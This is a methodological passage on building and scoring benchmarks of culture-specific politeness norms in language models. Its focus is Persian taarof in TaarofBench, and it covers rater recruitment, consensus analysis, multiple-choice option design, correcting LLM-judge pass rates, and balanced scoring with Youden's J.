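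Emigration is associated with a similar change. Haghighat's *Socio-Cultural Attitudes to Ta'arof among Iranian Immigrants in Canada* (2016) surveyed 60 first-generation immigrants in Saskatoon. Long-term residents reported using taarof less than recent arrivals did, both with Iranians and with other Canadians, and viewed it more negatively. Participants generally disliked the pressure it created and did not want to teach it to their children. Living in Canada may not have caused the difference, because people who already disliked taarof may have been more willing to stay. Either way, a native speaker who left Iran 20 years ago may label scenarios differently from one who still lives there, and researchers at foreign universities can recruit emigrants more easily.

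Both theses are small, and people may not describe their own manners accurately in a questionnaire. The theses still give test builders good reason to record age and country of residence. TaarofBench cites both as sources for customs such as insisting on paying a bill and inviting in someone who comes to the door. Its scenarios account for one person being senior to another, but not for two friends in their twenties following different rules from two friends in their fifties.

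### Ninety societies and four models

To compare communities, researchers need to ask them all the same questions. The Global Study of Everyday Norms collected ratings of its 150 scenarios in 90 societies between July 2023 and May 2024, using a questionnaire that local collaborators translated into 41 versions. Participants used a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate), and the researchers averaged the ratings for each scenario in each society. A typical average was based on 54 ratings.

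In September 2026, Eriksson and colleagues published a test of whether models know these averages. They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a society's name and a scenario, such as arguing at a party, and asked for the average rating that people in that society would give. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

A model can misrepresent the size of cultural differences or their order. To measure size, the researchers divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. To measure order, they correlated the estimates with the averages. Suppose three societies rate a behaviour at −1, 0 and 1. If a model estimates −0.5, 0 and 0.5, it has the order right, with a correlation of 1, but shows only half the variation. If it estimates 0, −1 and 1, it shows all the variation, but the correlation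 is only 0.5.

| Model | Share of the surveyed variation | The same, corrected for survey noise | Average correlation | The same, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 54% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 47% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 52% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 51% | 0.33 | 0.40 |

All four models made societies look too similar. Averages from small samples differ somewhat by chance, which exaggerates the differences between societies, so it matters that the figures were corrected for this. Even after correction, the models showed only about half of the variation between societies.

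The correlations varied widely by behaviour. GPT-5 averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. People may write more about cultural differences over kissing than over reading a newspaper, so models have more to learn from. This is a poor sign for tests of everyday politeness, because much of it consists of ordinary acts that few people write about.

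In a smaller test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, asking the questions in the survey's own language raised the average correlation slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12, but the models still showed too little variation. Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a useful comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, in English or in Arabic.

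The researchers also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three models, these ratings were closest to the same model's estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the ratings were compared with the survey results, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. The models' default ratings therefore resemble their own estimates of American norms more than they resemble what Americans reported.

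A model can predict norms well in general but predict the differences between societies poorly. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), a summary of the survey, describes the similarities between societies as much greater than the differences. A model that gave every society the same sensible ratings would rate laughing as more appropriate at a party than at a funeral, and would be right almost everywhere. But it would be useless for deciding how a label should change between Iran and Bangladesh. Test builders who ask a model to label scenarios country by country risk getting nearly the same labels for each one.

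The human averages are also limited because, on average, 70% of a society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. To address this, Eriksson and colleagues compared the students' averages with those of the full samples in 54 societies and found a correlation of 0.98. This offers limited reassurance, because the full samples included the same students, who usually made up most of them. A comparison between students and everyone else would be more informative.

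Better support comes from three questions about values that nationally representative surveys had also asked. Across societies, the two sets of results correlated at 0.73 for freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. Samples of this kind can therefore capture broad differences between countries. They would be less suitable for taarof, where older people seem to behave differently. An average for Iran could not show whether generations or regions disagree.

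### One key, several keys or a distribution

When members of a community differ, builders can use one answer key, a separate key for each group, or the full distribution of ratings.

A single answer key works if it follows a named standard. Sijan and colleagues used Standard Colloquial Bangla and accepted two pronouns where both were suitable. The main objection is that a standard usually reflects the manners of educated city people, so a model trained to meet it may treat everyone else's manners as mistakes. Defenders can reply that language examinations use standards in the same way, and that Sijan and colleagues explicitly deny that this standard is more correct than regional usage. That reply works only if people who report the score also name the standard. They could fairly describe a high-scoring model as good at urban, standard Bangla forms of address, but not as good at Bangladeshi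 manners in general.

With separate keys, older and younger Iranians could each have their own expected response to the popcorn offer. Specifying the age of the person in the scene, as the Iranian set and NormBank sometimes do, is different because the same raters still judge every version. The practical objection to separate keys is the amount of rating they require. Two age groups, two genders and three regions make 12 groups, and 11 raters from each would have to provide 59,400 judgements for 450 scenarios. Separate keys can also encourage stereotypes, since many young Iranians use taarof happily. Supporters can answer that builders need to separate only groups that are known to differ. For the overall use of taarof, Pourmohammadi's results support separating by age but not by gender. The scenario must then show which group's key applies, as a Hindu name does in the Bangla items, because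 a model can't adapt to an age that isn't indicated.

A distribution keeps all the ratings, so it can show that 70% of raters would insist on paying for the popcorn, or how many chose each point on a six-point scale. An average loses some of this information. If everyone in one community rates a behaviour at +0.5, and in another half choose +2.5 and half choose −1.5, the averages are the same, but in the second community any choice will displease many people. A model has to give one reply, and if it copied the distribution by insisting 70% of the time, it would give the less popular reply in three conversations out of ten. Test designers can instead use the distribution to identify scenarios where both replies are acceptable, or ask the model how many people would approve of each one.

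Builders should collect individual ratings along with the raters' backgrounds, even if they plan to publish a single answer key, because they can't recover the ratings from the key. With this data, they can later calculate a key for all raters or for one group.

### Testing whether a shared key exists

In the 1980s, anthropologists faced much the same problem when they asked people about local customs without knowing the correct answers. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder proposed a solution in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). Their method, cultural consensus analysis, uses the pattern of agreement among people to test whether they share one answer key and to estimate how well each person knows it.

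Suppose that each rater answers many questions with *L* options each. A rater's competence, *D*, is the probability of knowing the shared answer, and a rater who doesn't know it guesses at random. Two raters will agree whenever both know the answer, which happens with probability *D*₁*D*₂. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree with probability 1/*L*. The expected share of matching answers is therefore

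*m* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*

This can be rearranged to give

*D*₁*D*₂ = (*L* × *m* − 1) / (*L* − 1)

For example, suppose three people classify scenarios as ritual-expected or direct-expected, so *L* is 2. Ali and Sara give the same answer 70% of the time, Ali and Reza 74%, and Sara and Reza 65%. The products of their competences are 0.40, 0.48 and 0.30. Multiplying the two products that include Ali, dividing by the third and taking the square root gives Ali's competence, √(0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30) = 0.8. The same steps give 0.5 for Sara and 0.6 for Reza, all without knowing the correct answers.

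With only three raters, some set of competences will usually fit. With more raters there are many more pairs than competences, so the researchers can test the assumption of a shared key. They use factor analysis to check whether one number per person can account for all the matches. By the usual rule of thumb, a shared key is plausible if the first factor is at least three times as large as the second and nobody has a negative competence. The researchers then work out the key, giving more weight to raters with higher competence.

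The method can show consensus among the same people on one subject but not on another. In Romney, Weller and Batchelder's best-known example, Guatemalan women largely agreed about which illnesses were contagious but not about which called for hot or cold remedies. For taarof, raters might share one set of answers for gifts but not for splitting bills, so builders should test for consensus on each topic separately if they have enough scenarios.

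But the usual rule is quite lenient. Suppose a sample has two equally sized, equally competent groups whose answer keys differ on a share *q* of two-option questions. The first factor will then be (1 − *q*)/*q* times as large as the second. If *q* is one quarter, the ratio is 3. Older and younger Iranians could therefore disagree about a quarter of the scenarios and still appear to share a key. Builders should also compare the groups' answers to each scenario.

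The method has two other weaknesses. Its formula assumes that people who don't know an answer choose evenly among the options, but someone unsure about taarof may always choose to refuse. Two such people would often give the same answer without knowing the custom. The method also measures "competence" as agreement with the rest of the sample. If only one person in a group of American crowd workers knew the Cambodian custom, that person would receive a low score on questions about Cambodia, and the analysis would give their answers less weight. Cultural consensus analysis can show that the raters share an answer key, but ensuring that the key is the community's depends on careful recruitment.

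### When norms change

Even well-chosen raters can describe only the norms of their own time. The linguist Nanbakhsh cites studies showing that plain speech and words of solidarity such as "brother" and "sister" became more popular in Iran after the 1979 revolution. Labels collected in the 1970s for Persian forms of address would have been out of date within a few years.

Eriksson and colleagues compared the Global Study with a survey from about 20 years earlier and found that norms had become more permissive overall but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Builders therefore can't update an old test by making every label a little more lenient.

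TaarofBench combines sources from different periods. Its reference for offering others a place in a queue dates from 1997, while the Cultural Atlas entries are from 2024. Gohari Sadr and colleagues acknowledge that the set captures taarof at one moment. The native speakers' review helps because it shows what some Iranians accepted recently. Ziems and colleagues also note that they have no data on how quickly NormBank's labels will become unreliable.

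Some labels will probably become outdated sooner than others. The Iranian set labels it taboo for a woman to go without any hijab in the street, but many women in Tehran have done so since the protests that followed Mahsa Amini's death in custody in 2022, and raters in 2030 may not call it taboo. The expectation that guests praise a meal is likely to last longer.

Younger speakers may use less taarof than older speakers because the custom is disappearing, or because people use more of it as they get older, marry and entertain guests. Repeating the survey would help show which explanation is right. If Iranians who were in their twenties in 2018 still use little taarof in 2038, the custom is probably changing between generations, but if they speak like today's older people, age is the better explanation. Test builders could learn the same thing by giving the same scenarios to new raters every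 few years, with the same mix of ages each time.

### What to disclose about raters

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed that every language dataset come with a "data statement" describing the people who produced and labelled it. For a test of social norms, the statement should cover at least the following.

| Information | Why users of the test need it |
|---|---|
| The reference community | "Adults in Tehran" and "Persian speakers anywhere" require different raters |
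| How the builders found the raters | Colleagues and friends may share views that are less common elsewhere |
| Age, gender, religion, ethnicity, region and education | Each can affect which response seems appropriate |
| Where the raters live now, and for how long | Views of taarof differ with time spent abroad |
| Any part the raters played in writing the scenarios | Writers already know what answer they intended |
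| The dates of the labelling | Later users can tell which labels may be out of date |
| Which raters judged which scenarios, and how each voted | An overall summary can hide that no Hindu judged a Hindu item |

These details can put raters at risk. In a team of six, a religion and a degree may be enough to identify someone, and an Iranian who describes going without a hijab as normal may have good reason to stay anonymous. Builders can report age and region in broad categories, replace names with codes, and publish votes by group only where the group is large enough to protect its members. For sensitive scenarios, they can publish only the vote totals and share how votes match raters' backgrounds only with researchers who agree to keep it confidential.

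## Eliciting responses and judging them

Once a scenario has a label that its community supports, researchers have to get an answer from the model and decide whether it matches the label. The model can classify a behaviour, choose among written responses or reply in role. The same model can do well in one format and badly in another, so researchers should report the format with each score.

### Recognising, choosing and replying

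In the Iranian Social Norms set, the model only labels described behaviours. A program can score the labels instantly, but they don't test how the model would act in the situation. It might label accepting a driver's first offer to waive the fare as taboo, and still thank the driver and get out without paying when it plays the passenger.

Choosing among written responses is closer to acting, but the model is still shown the right response. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by asking eight models 59 questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria, once with four options and once without. Without options, the models had to explain their answers in two to four sentences. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time, but a native-speaking linguist rated only 2.3% of its explanations fully correct. Gemini 2.0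 Flash, the strongest model, scored 97.2% and 26.0% on the same two measures.

Part of this gap comes from the task, because a model can make more mistakes in several sentences than in a single letter. One linguist also did all the rating. But weak Igbo doesn't explain the gap, since only about 4% of the answers were correct even when the whole exchange was in English. Replying in role is less demanding than explaining a norm. For example, a model playing a passenger passes if it insists on paying, without having to explain taarof.

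Free replies are closest to ordinary use, but they have to be judged. A program may be enough for short factual answers. *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) standardised the word forms in Persian answers and measured how similar they were to the correct ones. This measure agreed with people's judgements more closely than judge models did. However, similarity is a poor guide to taarof, because "Let me pay" and "I'll let you pay" share most of their words, but the first offers to pay and the second lets the other person do so.

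Technical limits can also distort a score. Uzor and colleagues limited GPT-OSS 20B to 300 tokens (short pieces of text) for each multiple-choice answer. The model's reasoning often used up the whole limit, so 60.5% of its answers were empty and counted as wrong. When it answered with the options in their original order, it was right 97.0% of the time. Researchers should report empty and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

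### Writing unexpected responses

A multiple-choice item tests knowledge of a custom only if other cues don't reveal the answer. In BanglaSocialBench, some wrong options are absurdly rude, and the length of the options can also reveal the answer. The option that best fits the custom is clearly the longest in the published items about a guest who declines food, an encounter with a friend's parents in the street, and a failed entrance exam. In the item about the parents, that option is a full greeting that asks after their health, and the alternatives are to smile, look down or stay silent.

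Uzor and colleagues based each wrong option on a type of mistake, such as assuming a Western custom, substituting another ethnic group's custom or generalising about Africa, so a wrong answer shows which type the model made. But an option's wording can still reveal that it is wrong. One Igbo proverb teaches that people share resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. The Western option calls for "equal individual portions", divided "strictly" in the name of "absolute egalitarianism". Few proverbs in any culture teach that, so a model could reject the option without knowing the Igbo custom. Two of the models scored at least 99% on the English multiple-choice questions, which suggests that many wrong options were easy to reject.

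For the taxi scene, a writer could start every option with the same courtesy and keep the lengths nearly equal:

| Response | What choosing it would suggest |
|---|---|
| "That's very kind of you, but please let me pay for the ride." | The model knows the custom |
| "That's very kind of you, and I'll gladly accept the free ride." | It takes the offer literally |
| "That's very kind of you, but let me pay half of it." | It treats the offer as a question of fairness |
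| "That's very kind of you, and I'll pay when we next meet." | It treats the offer as a loan |

All four options are fluent and friendly, and "but" appears in both the right option and one wrong option. The writer should reuse similar options in a scene where accepting is expected, so that "let me pay" isn't always correct.

Two checks can expose remaining clues. The first is to show a model the options without the scene. If it picks the expected response much more than 25% of the time, the wording reveals the answer. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues used this kind of check in 2018 on a well-known test of logical inference, and a simple classifier got about two thirds of the items right after seeing only one of the two sentences in each. The second check is to change the order of the options. When Uzor and colleagues shuffled theirs, accuracy fell significantly for four of the eight models.

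Writers who make wrong options more courteous can also make them correct. In a BanglaSocialBench item, a relative invites someone who doesn't want to go to the family's village the next day. One option is to promise to go when time and circumstances allow, and another is to say "I will try to go tomorrow." The item is based on a rule that people should say "I will try" or "I will see" instead of refusing, so both options seem to fit. Native raters should therefore judge each option separately, without knowing which one the writer intended as correct.

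When two responses really are acceptable, the test can accept both, as Sijan and colleagues did for 157 of their 590 pronoun questions. With three options, guessing succeeds one third of the time when one form is acceptable and two thirds when two are, which gives the chance score:

(433 × 1/3 + 157 × 2/3) / 590 = 42.2%

Guessing succeeds more often on some question types than others, which can change how a result looks. It would score 25% on the social customs questions, which have four options and one right answer, and about 35% on the forms of address questions, which also include pronoun questions that are easier to guess. Llama 3 8B scored 46.2% on forms of address and 42.8% on social customs, so it was further above chance on customs even though its score there was lower.

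Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each of the three pronouns would make a correct guess much less likely, because random answers would get all three right only one time in eight.

### How TaarofBench judges a free reply

Gohari Sadr and colleagues use one prompt to get a reply and another to judge it. The first contains the scenario without its expected response. The second gives GPT-4 the scenario, the reply and the expected response, and asks for a yes or no answer to the question: "Does Person B's response meet the expectation?" The score is the share of replies that get a yes.

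GPT-4 needs to be given the expected response because it probably couldn't produce it reliably on its own. GPT-4o, a later model, usually failed when it had to perform the ritual. A judge with similar tendencies might approve of a colleague who accepts an offer of lunch at once. If the prompt states that the colleague should decline at first, the judge only has to check whether that happened. Other researchers can also read the expected response and dispute it, which they couldn't do if the judge relied on an unstated norm.

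The judge can still apply criteria that the written expectation doesn't include. In one scene, a grandfather invites his grandchild to sit in the front of the car, and the grandchild is expected to give the better seat to the senior person. Llama 3, answering as the grandchild, asked to sit in the back because it liked looking out of the window, and the judge failed the reply. After further training, it asked to sit in the back so as not to take the grandfather's seat, and the judge passed the reply. Both replies leave the front seat to the grandfather, which is all the written expectation requires. If the reason matters to Iranians, the expectation should mention it.

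### What a yes or no can miss

Replies that only partly refuse an offer are hard to score. In the popcorn scene, one of Llama 3's replies began by insisting on paying and ended with "let's split it 50/50." It failed, although the written expectation is to insist on paying and doesn't mention splitting. Iranians might find this reply less awkward than simply accepting, but a pass-or-fail score counts both as failures.

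The judge checks only whether a reply meets the cultural expectation, so a reply can pass without making sense in the scene. After training, the model told its friend at a cinema, "You're a guest in our home, it's the least I can do," and passed. A reply can also pass while giving a bad reason. When a woman offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as taarof requires, but said that men and women in Iran should not share food. This misrepresents the custom and could offend her.

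The opposite problem occurs when a reply is fitting but the writer didn't foresee it. In the coffee scene, the employee might tell the boss, "Please sit down, let me pour yours." This neither accepts nor declines, but some Iranians might consider it the most gracious reply. A judge that follows the expectation literally would fail it.

Builders could let the judge answer "unclear" and send the replies it can't decide on to native speakers. If the speakers approve a new kind of reply, the builders can add it to the expected response and judge every model's replies again. Builders should also ask separately whether each reply makes sense in the scene.

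### What 94% agreement shows

To check GPT-4's judgments, Gohari Sadr and colleagues labelled 50 randomly chosen replies by hand. GPT-4 agreed with 47 of their labels (94%). Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, about 84% to 98% by Wilson's method. GPT-4 might disagree with people on anywhere from one reply in 50 to one in six.

The figure also doesn't show which way GPT-4 erred. Three disagreements have little effect if they cancel out, but they raise every score if GPT-4 was too lenient each time. The figure combines both languages, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 judged Persian replies as well as English ones, which matters because the models scored higher in Persian. And if the people who labelled the replies also followed the written expectation, the check shows only that GPT-4 interprets it much as they do, not that other Iranians would find the replies appropriate.

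Using the same judge for training and testing is another problem. The researchers used their evaluation method to sort replies into good and bad examples, then trained Llama 3 to prefer the good ones. Llama 3's score on unseen ritual-expected scenarios rose from 37.2% to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%. Much of that gain is probably real, but the model may also have learned what GPT-4, the judge, tends to accept. Having native speakers judge a sample of the trained model's replies would help check this.

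### Correcting the pass rate

Researchers can correct the score if they know how often the judge makes each kind of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, where tests miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones.

Let *θ* be the true share of acceptable replies and *p* the share that the judge passes. The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of acceptable replies that it passes, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of unacceptable replies that it fails. The replies that pass are the acceptable ones it recognised plus the unacceptable ones it let through:

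*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for *θ*:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The best score on ritual-expected scenarios in TaarofBench was 41.7%. Suppose people had found 25 of the 50 checked replies acceptable and the rest unacceptable, and that all three disagreements went the same way.

| GPT-4's three errors | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Corrected score |
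|---|---|---|---|
| It passed unacceptable replies | 100% | 88% | 34% |
| It failed acceptable replies | 88% | 100% | 47% |

The same 94% agreement could therefore put the best model well below the non-Iranian participants, who scored 42.3%, or somewhat above them.

Even these corrected scores look more precise than they are. If GPT-4 correctly failed 22 of 25 unacceptable replies, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 70% to 96%. With perfect sensitivity, the corrected score could range from 17% to 39%. With 200 unacceptable replies and the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 30% to 36%. Labelling several hundred replies is still much less work than having people judge every reply from every model.

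The denominator in the formula is Youden's *J*. The correction becomes unstable when *J* is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If *J* is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the observed score becomes an error of five points in the corrected one, so a judge with a *J* that low needs replacing.

The judge's error rates must also be estimated on replies similar to those it will score. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), researchers estimated a judge's error rates on a full set of items, then used them to correct scores for easier groups within that set. Of the 35 corrected scores, 30 were above 100%, which is impossible. Test builders should therefore estimate error rates separately for ritual-expected and direct-expected scenarios, and for English and Persian.

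A different correction starts from human labels for a sample of one model's replies and uses the judge to adjust them. Suppose people pass 40% of the sample, while the judge passes 46% of the sample and 41.7% of all the model's replies. The sample was apparently a little easier than the rest, so the simplest version of the estimate lowers the human figure by the difference between the judge's two pass rates, to 40 + (41.7 − 46) = 35.7%. The full method, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls PPI++, varies the weight of this adjustment to reduce random error.

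### A more detailed rubric

Newer tests give the judge much more specific instructions. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to identify the relevant norms and pass them to another model that answers the user. To score advice on cultural questions, they had GPT-5.6 Luna list every norm each answer stated, then decide which matched a reference norm. "Coverage" is the share of answers with at least one match. "Faithfulness" is the share of an answer's stated norms that match, averaged over all answers.

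For another set of questions, the judge scored the generated norms from 0 to 4 for accuracy, relevance, completeness and overall quality. The prompt instructed it not to use its "own cultural memory" to support claims that the reference didn't. If the reference was irrelevant to the question, the judge had to flag the item, and the researchers left it out of the average. TaarofBench uses a shorter prompt without these two safeguards.

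Zhang and colleagues also checked the judge more thoroughly by having two people score 200 answers to 50 questions without knowing which system had written each answer. On coverage, the two raters' kappa with each other was 0.68, and their kappas with the judge were 0.67 and 0.71, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

But the judge's errors differed between systems. The judge gave NORMCRAFT 70% for coverage and a model fine-tuned to answer directly 64%, while human raters gave them 73% and 55%. NORMCRAFT's lead was therefore 6 points by the judge's scores and 18 by the human ones. Applying the same pair of error rates to both systems would not have fixed this, so researchers who compare models need human labels for each model.

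The detailed faithfulness score was also less repeatable. When the judge assessed 483 answers a second time, its coverage decision matched the first for 93.2% of them, but its faithfulness score matched exactly for only about 60%.

This rubric would not work unchanged for taarof. A passenger who says "Please, let me pay" follows a norm without stating it, so the rubric would find no stated norms to match and score the reply zero. A role-play version could list the moves in a reply, such as thanking, declining, insisting, offering to split and accepting. The expected response would specify which moves the scene requires, allows and rules out. For the 50/50 reply, the judge would record both the insistence and the offer to split, and Iranian raters could decide in advance whether that combination passes.

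### How judges compare with native speakers

Judges do much worse when they have to supply the cultural knowledge themselves. In *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh helped mark cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 long answers. In one story set in Bangladesh, for example, a character goes to a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 score of only 0.51. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked themselves.

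The judges were better at spotting language mistakes and false facts than at noticing missing cultural context. Giving one judge definitions and examples of each kind of error raised the share of errors it found from 34% to 39%, but it also produced more false alarms, and its F1 score barely changed. Instructions can't supply knowledge that a judge lacks, which is a good reason to give it the expected response.

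Fluency can hide cultural errors. Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's judgments of 1,238 answers with their linguist's. The two agreed closely on language quality (kappa = 0.83) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (kappa below 0.12), where Gemini was too lenient. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore advises researchers to treat linguistic and cultural competence separately.

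Judges can also be too strict. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) reports that, across ten African languages, GPT-5.2 generally gave language lessons lower scores than native speakers did. No single adjustment would correct the judges' scores in both studies.

A judge's accuracy in one community may not carry over to another. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared judges' ratings of AI-generated stories with those of representatives from five African communities. For the Hausa, the judges' scores correlated with the community's at 0.67 to 0.80. For the AmaXhosa, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Hausa raters agreed well with one another, but Xichangana raters agreed poorly, which leaves no clear standard for a judge to meet.

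Errors like these can reverse a ranking. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) studied Bashkir, a language spoken in Russia, and found that judge models rated one model's Bashkir above another's, while native speakers preferred the other model's.

These studies used different tasks and judges, so they don't show exactly how much it helps to give the judge the expected response. Researchers could measure this on TaarofBench by having the same judge score the same replies with and without the expected response, then comparing both sets of scores with those of Iranian raters.

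### Rituals that take several turns

Taarof often takes more than one reply. An employee who is offered a gift should decline before accepting, but TaarofBench scores only the next turn, so a model can fit the whole ritual into one reply. In one scene, a host tips a cleaner, who should hesitate before taking the money. The trained Llama 3 replied, "It's nothing, just doing my job," then gave thanks and a blessing in the same reply. The reply passed, although in a real exchange the host would probably have a chance to insist before the cleaner accepted.

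Single-turn tests put every model in the same situation and prevent a mistake on one item from affecting the next. Builders can also test a later stage of an interaction by describing what has already happened, as in the chocolate scene. But because the description supplies the earlier good behaviour, the test doesn't show whether the model would have declined the earlier offers by itself.

A longer test could continue the taxi scene. If the passenger insists on paying, the driver waves the money away again. If the passenger insists once more, the driver either names the fare or makes clear that the ride really is free. The passenger should pay if the driver names a fare, and may need to accept gracefully if the ride is free. A model that has only learned to refuse offers would pass the early turns and fail the last one.

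Another language model could play the driver, but it might accept the money too soon or press the offer for too long, leaving the passenger in a conversation that no Iranian would have. Having native writers prepare the driver's lines for each likely reply is safer. If a passenger accepts the offer at once, the scene ends and the later turns count as not reached, because scoring them as failures would count one mistake several times.

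Researchers should report success rates for each turn as well as for the whole exchange. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at each of three turns would complete only about 51% of exchanges (0.8³) if its errors were independent. The whole-exchange rate better reflects how often a conversation would go smoothly, and researchers can use the per-turn rates to see where it goes wrong.

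## Turning judgements into scores

Once a judge has passed or failed every reply, researchers have to summarise several hundred results in a few numbers. They usually report overall accuracy, the share of all scenarios that a model passed, but this can be badly misleading when a test has two kinds of scenario.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. The models mostly gave plain answers, so they met the expectation in 76% to 93% of direct-expected scenarios but only 34% to 42% of ritual-expected ones. Their overall scores, between 52.0% and 56.2%, could therefore be mistaken for random guessing. Scores for 2026 models do not seem to have been published.

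A program that always performed the ritual would score about 70%, beating all five, because it would pass every ritual-expected scenario and these make up about 70% of the set. It would fail every direct-expected scenario, so its Youden's *J*, the sum of the two success rates minus one, would be zero.

| Who or what answers | Ritual-expected | Direct-expected | Overall, weighted 70 to 30 | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
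| A rule that always performs the ritual | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| A rule that never performs it | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 41.7% | About 85% | 55% | 0.27 |
| Non-Iranian participants | 42.3% | 81.8% | 54% | 0.24 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% | 68% | 0.47 |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% | 85% | 0.73 |

Llama 3's 85% follows from its other two scores. The rule has about the same overall accuracy as heritage speakers, who grew up hearing Persian at home, although it treats a boss's coffee and a gala souvenir the same way. Heritage speakers score much higher than the rule on *J*.

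Following the rule takes some skill, because the ritual differs from scene to scene. A program would have to refuse the coffee, play down the compliment and insist on paying the bill, so one that only refused things would score lower. The rule is still a useful baseline, because training can easily push a model towards it.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend *J* for choosing judge models in *Balanced Accuracy*, because accuracy and F1 shift with the mix of classes. They also point out that balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two success rates, ranks judges in the same order, since it equals (*J* + 1)/2. The same argument applies to the models being judged. Suppose one model passes 40% of ritual-expected scenarios and 90% of direct-expected ones, while another passes 80% and 50%, so both have a *J* of 0.30 whatever the mix. The second model has higher accuracy with TaarofBench's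 mix (71% to 55%), but the first does if the mix is reversed (75% to 59%).

Overall accuracy would be the right measure if the mix of scenarios matched the situations in which people will use the model. Nobody has counted how often Iranian conversations call for taarof, so the 70% share reflects how the builders wrote the set.

### Figures that do not fit together

Readers can check an overall score using the success rate on each type of scenario and the proportion of each type. DeepSeek V3 passed 36.6% of the ritual-expected scenarios and reportedly 56.2% overall, the highest of the five models. If 70% of the scenarios were ritual-expected and 30% direct-expected, it would have needed to pass about 102% of the direct-expected ones, which is impossible.

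The split is not exactly 70–30, but that doesn't solve the problem. The percentages in the fine-tuning results fit only certain whole numbers of scenarios. They suggest a test set of 78 ritual-expected and 27 direct-expected scenarios, and a training set with 231 ritual-expected ones. That would leave 114 direct-expected scenarios among the 345 in the training set, though the training percentages fit 112. The full set would then have 309 ritual-expected and 141 direct-expected scenarios. This corresponds to 103 and 47 originals with two variants each, which fits the total of 150 originals. With this split, DeepSeek V3 would still have needed 99% on the direct-expected scenarios, and no model scored above 93%.

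The overall score may be an unweighted average of the two rates. This would require 76% for DeepSeek V3, which is possible, but 68% for Llama 3, which is below the lowest reported score. Llama 3's overall score of 54.8% is also the same as its score on the training scenarios alone. This could be a coincidence, or the overall scores may not cover all 450 scenarios. Until the counts are clear, DeepSeek V3's first place means little, and the scores by scenario type are safer to use.

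### What fine-tuning changed

Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 in two ways. They used supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate approved replies, and Direct Preference Optimization, a preference-training method, to train it to favour the better reply in a pair. They then tested each version on 105 scenarios not used in its training. The counts below come from the reported percentages.

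| Version of Llama 3 | Ritual-expected, of 78 | Direct-expected, of 27 | Overall | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29 (37.2%) | 17 (63.0%) | 43.8% | 0.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46 (59.0%) | 21 (77.8%) | 63.8% | 0.37 |
| Preference training | 62 (79.5%) | 19 (70.4%) | 77.1% | 0.50 |
| For comparison, always performing the ritual | 78 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 74.3% | 0 |

By overall accuracy, the model scored well below the constant rule after supervised fine-tuning and only three scenarios above it after preference training. Both versions do better on *J*. They scored slightly higher on direct-expected scenarios than the model did before training. If training had only taught the model to refuse more often, its score on those scenarios would have fallen and *J* would have stayed near zero.

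The researchers also tried putting 12 worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic, without any training. This raised the score on ritual-expected scenarios to 57.6%, or about 45 of 78, one fewer than with supervised fine-tuning. But they give no direct-expected score for this condition, so it is unclear whether the examples taught the model when taarof applies or only made it refuse more.

### What *J* assumes about a failure

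Youden designed *J* for tests with two outcomes, where a wrong answer for one class is the right answer for the other. Role-play replies don't always fit this pattern. When the cooking instructor offers cake, a student can fail by refusing it, which is misplaced taarof, or by accepting it with an insulting joke. Only the refusal shows that the student misjudged when the ritual applies.

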